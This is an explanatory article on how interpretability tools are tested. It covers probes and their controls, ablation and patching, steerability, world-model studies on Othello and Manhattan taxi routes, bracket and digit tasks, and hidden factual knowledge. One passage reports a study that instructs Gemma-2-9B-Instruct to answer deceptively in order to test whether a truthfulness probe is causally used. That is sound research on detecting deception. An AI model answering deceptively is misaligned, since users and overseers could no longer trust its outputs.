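# What tests of a model's internal representations show about its accuracy, its steerability and its free-running output

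## Four questions about an internal state, and how each is tested

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network turns its input into a long series of vectors (lists of numbers), one after another, and computes its output from the last one. These intermediate vectors are the network's *internal states*, or activations. The network learns to compute these numbers during training, and nobody assigns them a meaning. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn an internal state into something a person can understand, such as a label, a word or a sentence. They usually test a tool by checking whether it returns what they expected.

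A tool can pass that check even when the model's answer is wrong, when changing the state has no effect on behaviour, or when the text the model goes on to write has little to do with what the tool returned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They accept a successful reading as evidence that a state contains information, but they consider it a misuse to conclude from the reading alone that the model uses that information or is safe.

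### From text to internal states

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this case. Each layer has two parts. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text (in GPT-style models, only from earlier ones), and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

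state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The state at layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus everything the first twenty layers have added to it. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and most of their tools read from it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs again.

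### The four questions

Suppose a model is about to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and a tool applied to the model's internal state at the last word returns "Canberra". A researcher can ask four questions about this state, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state decode as expected? | Apply a decoding method to states from fresh inputs | The method returns the expected label, word or output, and does so better than suitable controls |
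| Is the output accurate? | Compare the model's output with an outside standard, such as a reference answer | The output is correct |
| Does changing the state steer behaviour? | Alter the state while the model runs, and make matched random changes for comparison | Behaviour changes as predicted, and the random changes have little effect |
| Does free-running text follow the state? | Let the model write on its own, then alter the state and let it write again | The text agrees with the reading and changes when the state changes |

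The model might write "Sydney" even though the tool returned "Canberra". Or both might give "Sydney", in which case the tool has succeeded even though the model's answer about Australia's capital is wrong. The "expected" reading is the truth in some decoding tests and the model's own output in others. A method scored against the model's output can get a perfect score on a model that is always wrong.

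### Ways to decode a state

A *probe* is among the most widely used methods. Researchers run the model on many labelled inputs and save the vector at one layer and position for each. They then fit a small separate model that predicts the label from the vector, while the large model's own weights stay fixed, and they score the probe on inputs that they kept out of the fit. A linear probe has the form

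φ(h) = w · h + b

where h is the internal state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Multiplying h by w entry by entry and summing gives a single number. For a quantity such as distance, that number is the prediction; for a yes-or-no property, researchers compare it with a threshold. The weights w also define a direction in the space of possible states, which matters later, because researchers often try to steer a model by moving its state along that direction.

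The *logit lens* needs no fitting. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied the unembedding matrix, which the model uses on its final vector, to vectors from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. This gives a ranking of words at each layer. On the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, GPT-2 first favoured "oreceptor" as the continuation of "an aut" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final one a comma, where the abstract has "billion". In that last case, the lens worked properly and showed how the model reached a wrong prediction.

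The lens can also miss information that a model has. When a text repeated a phrase about plasma, GPT-2 correctly predicted the repeated word, but the lens ranked "plasma" first only in the very last layers, although the model evidently had access to it. The unembedding matrix fits the format of the final layer, and earlier layers need not use the same format. A network that rotated its vectors at every layer could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while the lens returned nonsense. Later variants address this mismatch. The tuned lens fits a separate translation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a state on later outputs.

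Another approach is to describe the state in words and test the description by *reconstruction*. One model receives the state and writes a text about it. A second model receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. A standard measure of the result is the unexplained variance,

average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, h̄ is the mean of all the states and ‖ ‖² is the squared length. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the text was of no more use than guessing the mean every time. Natural language autoencoders work in this way. The score belongs to the vector, however, and a text can support a good reconstruction while some of its sentences are false. Barez and colleagues describe a related weakness in models that researchers train to answer questions about a state: such a model may recover the original input text from the state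 and then infer a plausible answer from that text, without reporting anything about the computation.

### Why a probe needs controls

High probe accuracy has two possible sources, the state and the probe. If a probe is flexible enough and has enough training data, it can learn almost any task from almost any vector that preserves the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much the probe contributes. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the task of labelling each word with its part of speech, from a set of 45 tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference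 between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe and source of the states | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP probe, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear probe, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

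The MLP probe beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on meaningless ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Hewitt and Liang partly fixed this by cutting the MLP probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy only from 97.3 to 97.2 per cent.

The last row of the table is an untrained-model baseline. A network with random weights processed ELMo's basic word vectors, and a linear probe on its output still identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, only 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer. The control scores suggest that training added more information about parts of speech to the second layer than this small gap indicates. The probe could memorise word identities much more easily from the untrained network than from the second layer, so its accuracy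 on the second layer must depend more on something other than word identity.

A weakness of selectivity is that it relies on the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this assumption by running the control task on a randomly initialised model, and control accuracy dropped substantially. The states therefore contribute to the control score too, so a probe that is good at extracting word identity, which the states do hold, will look less selective. Even a probe that passes both controls shows only that the information is available. Testing whether the model uses it requires experiments that change the state.

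### Changing a state while the model runs

*Ablation* removes something from the state and lets the computation continue. To ablate a probe's direction w, researchers subtract the part of the state that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

After the removal, the probe gives the same reading for every input. If the model's behaviour changes more than it does when a random part of similar size is removed, the removed part contributed to that behaviour. If the behaviour stays the same, the result is less informative, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

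Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation with matched controls to test a probe for truthfulness. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a state into thousands of components called features, and ranked the features in two ways: by how closely they lined up with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Over five repeated runs, the gap between the shared and the probe-only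 features was narrower (10.5 against 5.9 per cent).

In a sample of 800 statements, the intervention changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true", but accuracy did not rise above its starting level of 40 per cent. Steering and output accuracy need separate tests because an intervention can control an output without improving it.

*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of a model to another. The researcher runs the model on a source input and saves a state, then runs it on a target input and replaces the corresponding state with the saved one. If the output moves from the target's answer towards the source's answer, the copied state carried something the model uses. A common score is the shift produced by the patch divided by the full difference between the two original outputs. A score of 1 means the patch recovered the whole difference, and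 0 means it had no effect.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes and patching on an image model that they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe on the image patches that contained shapes recovered the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those patches' states into another run did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying the state of a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the prediction from 1 to 2, even though that shape was present in both images. A weak probe result therefore does not prove that a state is irrelevant. The model and images were synthetic and simple, and Huang and Chang checked 20 image pairs, so the experiment shows that such mismatches occur but not how common they are.

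The two kinds of evidence can also agree. *Representational Mode*, an online guide to standards of evidence in interpretability, uses grammatical number in a small version of GPT-2 as a template. A probe separates singular from plural subjects with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 per cent on random labels. Swapping the corresponding direction between "The cat sits" and "The cats sit" changes the verb form the model predicts, with a success rate of 0.72, compared with 0.03 for a random direction.

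### A state with two numbers

A toy example shows how a perfectly accurate probe can fail every other test. The state consists of two numbers, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and they are equal in all the available data. The model outputs "yes" if b is 1 and "no" if b is −1, regardless of a. A researcher fits a probe to predict the output, and the fitted probe happens to use only a, yet it predicts every output in the data correctly.

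| Change to the state | (a, b) | Probe predicts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| Flip a | (−1, 1) | no | yes |
| Flip b | (1, −1) | yes | no |

Flipping a changes the probe's prediction but not the model's output, and flipping b changes the output but not the prediction. The probe also fails without any intervention on new data in which a and b no longer always match. If they are independent in that data, the probe is right half the time, and if they are always opposite, it is never right.

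The original data contains only the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a probe on a and a probe on b have identical accuracy and selectivity, and the data can't reveal any difference between them. A third probe, which averages the two numbers, is also perfectly accurate, and steering along its direction moves a and b together and flips the output. All three probes have the same perfect score but give different results under steering. A failed attempt to steer is therefore evidence against the direction the researcher tried, but only weak evidence against the idea that the model uses the property at all.

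Ablation can miss a value that the model uses. If we change the model slightly so that its output depends on the sign of a + b, setting a to zero leaves every output unchanged, because b alone still gives the right sign.

### Decodability and steerability defined

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, turned these distinctions into definitions. Let x be an input, z(x) the state it produces at some layer, and ζ(x) the true value of the property of interest. For a set D of K examples, the *risk* of a probe φ is its average error,

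R(φ; D) = (1/K) Σ L(φ(z(x)), ζ(x))

where L is a measure of error such as the squared difference. A property is *weakly decodable* if a linear probe has low risk on fresh examples of the same kind as its training data. For *strong decodability*, the researcher applies a transformation T that changes the very thing on which the property depends, for example by replacing an object's name in an instruction. The same probe, without any refitting, must then have low risk on the changed inputs T(x), measured against their new true values. In the toy example, the probe on a passes the weak test and fails the strong one as soon as T changes b alone.

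*Steerability* concerns the model's behaviour. The researcher shifts the state along the probe's direction by just enough to make the probe read the new value:

z̃ = z(x) + [ζ(T(x)) − ζ(x)] w / ‖w‖²

The model then runs on from z̃. The *steerability risk* is the average distance between the behaviour that follows and the behaviour that the model shows when it really receives T(x):

R_S = (1/K) Σ d(π(z̃), π(z(T(x))))

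Here π is the model's distribution over outputs or actions, and d measures the difference between two distributions. This standard is demanding because a shift must change behaviour in the way that a real change of input would have, not merely disturb the model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the definitions to π0.5, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They tested for task progress, measured as the share of time remaining in a demonstration. A linear probe explained 95 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.95), and a control with shuffled labels confirmed that the result did not come from the probe's capacity. But when they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction, so that the robot in the recording was making no progress on the stated task, the probe's output hardly changed, apparently because it had learned to track only the images.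 They trained a second probe on a deeper layer, using examples with swapped instructions. This probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33.

In the steering test, shifting the state by a fifth of a task at the first layer had no visible effect on the progress readings at later layers, and it did not bring the robot's actions closer to those of a later stage of the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this result narrow because they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength. As the toy example shows, another direction with similar accuracy might have behaved differently.

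A signal that does not steer can still be useful for monitoring. The same team raised an alarm whenever the progress reading fell behind schedule, and tested whether this picked out runs in which they had blurred the camera images, shifted their colours, added noise to them or blocked part of the view. Such results are usually reported as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative cases score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The progress alarm reached 0.96 for whole runs, compared with 0.89 for the better of two detectors trained on other kinds of disturbance. An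 AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not set a threshold for the alarm, and where real failures are rare, even a high value can come with many false alarms.

### Supplied text and free-running text

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The earlier tokens can come from the evaluator or from the model. Under *teacher forcing*, the evaluator provides the correct token at every step, whatever the model would have chosen, and scores only the next prediction. In *free-running generation*, each new token depends on the tokens the model has already produced. Teacher forcing takes little compute and makes results easy to compare, because every model predicts the same text. But it replaces each mistake with the correct token before the next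 step. If a model chose the right token 99 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, its accuracy under teacher forcing would be 99 per cent, but only about 37 per cent of its free-running texts of 100 tokens would contain no errors. In practice errors are seldom independent, since a wrong word early on can change everything after it.

Decoding tests often use supplied text as well. The researcher feeds the model a prepared passage and reads the state at a chosen word, and the model writes nothing of its own. To test *generation faithfulness*, the agreement of freely written text with the state, the researcher has the model write and checks whether the text agrees with the tool's reading of the state. The prompt could cause both the state and the text, so the researcher must also change the state and generate again to see whether the text depends on it.

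Suppose the two-number model writes two words instead of one. The first is "yes" or "no" according to b, as before, and the second repeats the first. When b has the wrong value, free-running generation produces two wrong words. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct first word, the model repeats it, and the second word counts as correct. Changing b after the first word is written doesn't affect the second, because the second depends on the text already written and not on the state that a probe would read.

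## Models of board games, street maps and brackets, where the true state is known

The two-number model was easy to judge because its rules fix the correct state. Researchers can judge real networks almost as easily if they train them on sequences that follow exact rules, such as the moves of a board game. A short program can then compute the true position after any series of moves and list the legal moves even for a position that never came up. Researchers can use these results to label data correctly for a probe and to predict precisely how an edit to the internal state should change the output.

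### The Othello board

Much of this work builds on a model trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model learned only to predict the next move and never received the board, the rules or the colours of the discs.

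Li and colleagues trained one version of their Othello model on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain the low error rate, because when they left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the model still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

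Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. A two-layer MLP probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares after the seventh layer, compared with 26.2 per cent at the same layer of the untrained network. The probe's capacity therefore does not explain its success, and they concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

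Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. With these labels, linear probes on the same model reached up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty". The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. An MLP probe can compute this either-or condition, but a linear probe cannot, even from a state that holds in the simplest form both whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours".

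Both teams also edited the board. Li and colleagues picked a square, for example a white disc that was to become black, and adjusted the internal state at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe reported the new colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier states that still reflect the old board. Nanda and colleagues simply added a vector at every layer:

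h′ = h + α w

Here w is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square, and α sets the strength. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the score counts the mistakes in the model's N highest-ranked moves, including both the illegal moves on the list and the legal moves missing from it. Nanda and colleagues give these averages for 1,000 test positions:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient descent with an MLP probe | Added vector |
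|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The baseline here is the unedited model rather than a randomly edited one, but a random edit would be very unlikely to produce the right new list of legal moves. The edits by Li and colleagues worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Othello-GPT therefore passes the steering test as well as the decoding test.

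The model's internal board does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the logit lens often ranked all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first had all 64 squares right. Late in a game most of the empty squares are legal moves, so the model may have a simpler method that does not need the full board. Edits to the internal board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that the model uses both methods.

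Later studies recovered the board from other models' internal representations. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can do this even with a single-layer Othello model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the game and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without supervision.

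### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 will predict a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. Only a test that looks many moves ahead can show that this model does not track the state of the board.

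Their tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. In such a world, the Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that two states which really differ can be told apart by some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. The shortest continuations of this kind form the *boundary* between the two states. A model has a boundary too. After two sequences s₁ and s₂, it consists of the shortest continuations that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂, where accepting a continuation means giving each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, here 0.01. Two scores compare the boundaries:

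recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂

precision = share of the model's boundary that is really legal from the first state and illegal from the second

The *distinction test* uses sequences that lead to different states and gives both scores. The *compression test* uses two different sequences that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. The model scores 1 if its own boundary is also empty, and 0 if it accepts even one continuation after one sequence but not the other. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair and could have missed discrepancies, so their compression scores are upper limits.

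For their main experiment, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated turn-by-turn directions on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with random disturbances to imitate traffic, and one on random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

| Training data | Next turn legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
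|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Disturbed shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained models pass the decoding test and also do well in free-running generation. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes they wrote for new pairs of start and destination were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. But when two routes led to the same corner with the same destination, the same model usually gave different predictions for each about where one could go next, so its predictions must depend on something about the route besides the corner it leads to. The random-walk model's compression score was perfect when Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, but fell to 0.50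 when they looked at full continuations.

The two shortest-path models may have low distinction recall partly because legal but roundabout turns are rare in their training data. This explanation does not apply to the random-walk model, which was trained on many kinds of route and still failed the compression test for half of the states.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's directions, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map from the random-walk model contained streets that left an intersection in an impossible direction and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the false streets in the model's map.

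Random detours showed the practical effect of the models' incoherent maps. Each detour replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal turn. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk model's map was also incoherent, but 74 per cent of its routes were still valid when three quarters of its turns were replaced. An incoherent map therefore does not always lead to poor performance, and in this experiment the distinction scores predicted robustness better than the compression scores did.

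The two versions of Othello-GPT also scored very differently on these tests. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the championship version scored 0.00 and 0.27. With random detours in 10 per cent of moves, 97 per cent of the random-games version's games were valid, compared with 5 per cent for the championship version. Vafa and colleagues say that the two models had performed similarly on earlier tests. In the original figures, the championship version did make more illegal moves, and its best MLP probe was wrong on 9.4 per cent of squares, compared with 1.7 per cent for the other version, but those figures gave no sign that it would do this badly.

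These tests measure only what the model accepts and writes. Vafa and colleagues did not alter the internal representation of location that their probe read, so the taxi results do not show how much the models use it.

A related study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), used an *inductive bias probe* to test a model trained on the orbits of planets. Unlike the probes above, this test examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of information about a new task. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions of force should follow Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance. The model predicted the orbits accurately, but when the researchers applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits given data, to its force predictions, they got a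 nonsensical law. Models that did better on such tests also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depend on the same underlying rules. Because the test measures generalisation, it does not show whether a linear probe could find the true force in the model's internal states.

### Brackets: depth, distance and the top of the stack

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model uses the quantities that probes find in it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer, one-head transformers on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack. The *depth* is the number of brackets still open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. The *distance* between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the tree formed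 by the nesting.

The models were almost always right, even when the matching bracket was ten or more positions back. A probe on the internal state identified the top of the stack with 100 per cent accuracy. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. But the distance probe's R² was −0.17, so its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

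Sharma and colleagues then compared removing the directions that the distance probe used with removing the same number of random directions. Separately, they compared blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket with blocking a random link.

| Intervention | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Lost with the random counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 | 19.7 |
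| Remove 8 distance directions | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| Remove 16 distance directions | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| Block attention to the top of the stack | 96.7 | 1.4 |

Removing the depth directions also did not hurt the predictions of the models trained on harder brackets. Removing random directions did more damage than removing the distance probe's directions, so the probe had evidently picked out a part of the state that the final prediction hardly depends on.

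Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model's attention step probably does use depth and distance to find the correct bracket. Attention compares a *query* vector from the current position with *key* vectors from earlier positions and gives the most weight to the best match. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They had fitted the probes to the output of the final block, after attention has run, so a direction can be harmless to remove there even if it was necessary earlier. However, the appendix reports no comparison with randomly chosen directions for the queries and keys, and removing any 8 of 64 dimensions may do some harm.

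The contrast in the table also depends on the type of intervention. Removing the top-of-stack direction from the internal state did far less damage than blocking the attention link, although the model clearly relies on the top of the stack. If Sharma and colleagues had only removed directions, they might have concluded that the model used none of the three quantities.

A similar pattern appeared in a model trained on template sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model partly used the other layer to find the subject, so attention had to be blocked in both layers.

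### Reading off a digit in another number base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used a task with an explicit formula. The model receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and must give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, the steps are 7² = 49, then 500 / 49 ≈ 10.2, which rounds down to 10, and finally 10 mod 7 = 3. The natural guess is that the model computes these quantities in this order.

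Three ten-layer transformers with different random starting weights averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of number and base they had not seen. In this free-running evaluation, the models wrote both digits of the answer themselves. Linear probes seemed to confirm the guess. At the position of the token for D, they recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00, and both N / B^D and its rounded-down value with an R² of 0.96. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50. But an untrained network also allowed good predictions of some of these quantities, sometimes nearly as good as those from the trained one.

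Darade and Thorat tested what the answer positions read from the position of D by replacing the attention keys and values there with ones from another prompt. (*Values* are the vectors that attention copies across once the keys have determined the weights.) If the quotient N / B^D travelled along this link, a prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer. When the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, however, the model gave its original answer 100 per cent of the time. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The link carries the digit position, even though the state it reads from also contains the quotient.

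A search for the most important attention links found that the three inputs reached the answer positions mostly by separate paths. A reduced model with about a fifth of the candidate links still answered 93.4 per cent of the questions correctly. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, and the model may carry out something like the formula there. They therefore claim only that their experiment rules out the position of D computing the quotient and passing it on.

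### When a flexible mapping fits any algorithm

The probes and edits above are mostly simple. A more ambitious approach tests whether a whole network implements a given algorithm. It requires a reversible map φ that translates an internal state into the algorithm's variables. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, translates both states, and replaces one variable's values in the first with those from the second. The researcher then uses the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an ordinary state and lets the network finish running. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same replacement. The share of tests that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If φ leaves the state unchanged, the procedure is ordinary activation patching.

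Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
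- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Because each state comes from only one input, one can build a map that holds the algorithm's variables and, after an exchange, returns a state from which the network gives the required output. The map itself then computes the algorithm. The theorem covers exchanges between states that real inputs produce, and it proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

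In experiments, flexible maps could be learned even where the last assumption fails. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with Kristi giving something to someone, so that the correct next word is "Juana". Using a neural network as the map, they matched an algorithm for this task to randomly initialised language models with 100 per cent accuracy. They also matched it to small trained models that could not do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, a map with eight layers gave near-perfect results at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's results improved roughly in step with the model's own ability.

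Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with flexible probes, and interventions do not remove it. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy depends on the map's complexity. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the right balance. Limiting the map's capacity can also hide a real feature, as happened with the linear probes for black and white discs. Researchers therefore need to report the map's capacity and its score on an untrained network alongside the result. The Othello edits do well by this standard because adding a single vector is too simple an operation to compute a new list of legal moves.

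Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. The maps for the sentence task worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. A map that had captured how the model processes names in general should have worked on both sets.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, propose using a second set of rules to control for the probe's own contribution to its score. They studied a model trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid, and asked whether the model's internal states contain the robot's intermediate positions. They fit one probe to the true positions and another to the positions that would result if the commands had different effects. Both probes read the same states and can learn equally complicated tasks. If the alternative rules are at least as easy to learn and the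 probe for the true rules still scores higher, the difference must come partly from the model. Jin and Rinard give exact conditions for "at least as easy". The test does not require training a second language model, but it does require a plausible alternative set of rules, which is easy to write for a robot on a grid and much harder for ordinary language.

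## Factual questions: correct answers inside, wrong answers outside

To test a model on factual questions, researchers need an answer key from outside the model. A short program can compute the true position in a board game, but not who wrote a novel or which company built a bus. Researchers also need to distinguish a decoder that predicts what the model will say from one that predicts what is true.

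Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A decoder reads the internal state just before each answer and predicts that answer correctly 980 times, a score of 98 per cent. Those correct predictions include at least 280 of the model's 300 wrong answers. Scored against the answer key, the decoder would be right on 680 to 720 questions, depending on its 20 misses. A decoder that always identified the true answer would score only 70 per cent at predicting the model's answers, because the two would match on only 700 questions.

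Researchers train a probe to predict the model's coming answer by labeling each state with what the model went on to write, but a probe for the truth needs labels from an answer key. The two sets of labels are identical on the 700 questions that the model gets right, so only the 300 errors can show which property a probe has learned. The coming answer can be ambiguous if the model reasons in writing first. In some of the tests in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), probes recovered a candidate that the model was about to mention much better than they recovered its final answer.

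### Ranking answers from inside and outside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs show. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones:

K = pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

K works like an AUROC computed within a single question.

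The result depends on where the scores come from. An *external* score uses only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model answers "correct" when asked to judge a proposed answer. An *internal* score can use the model's internal states. Theirs came from a linear probe that took the state for a question and a proposed answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external score.

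One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave these scores:

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
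| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

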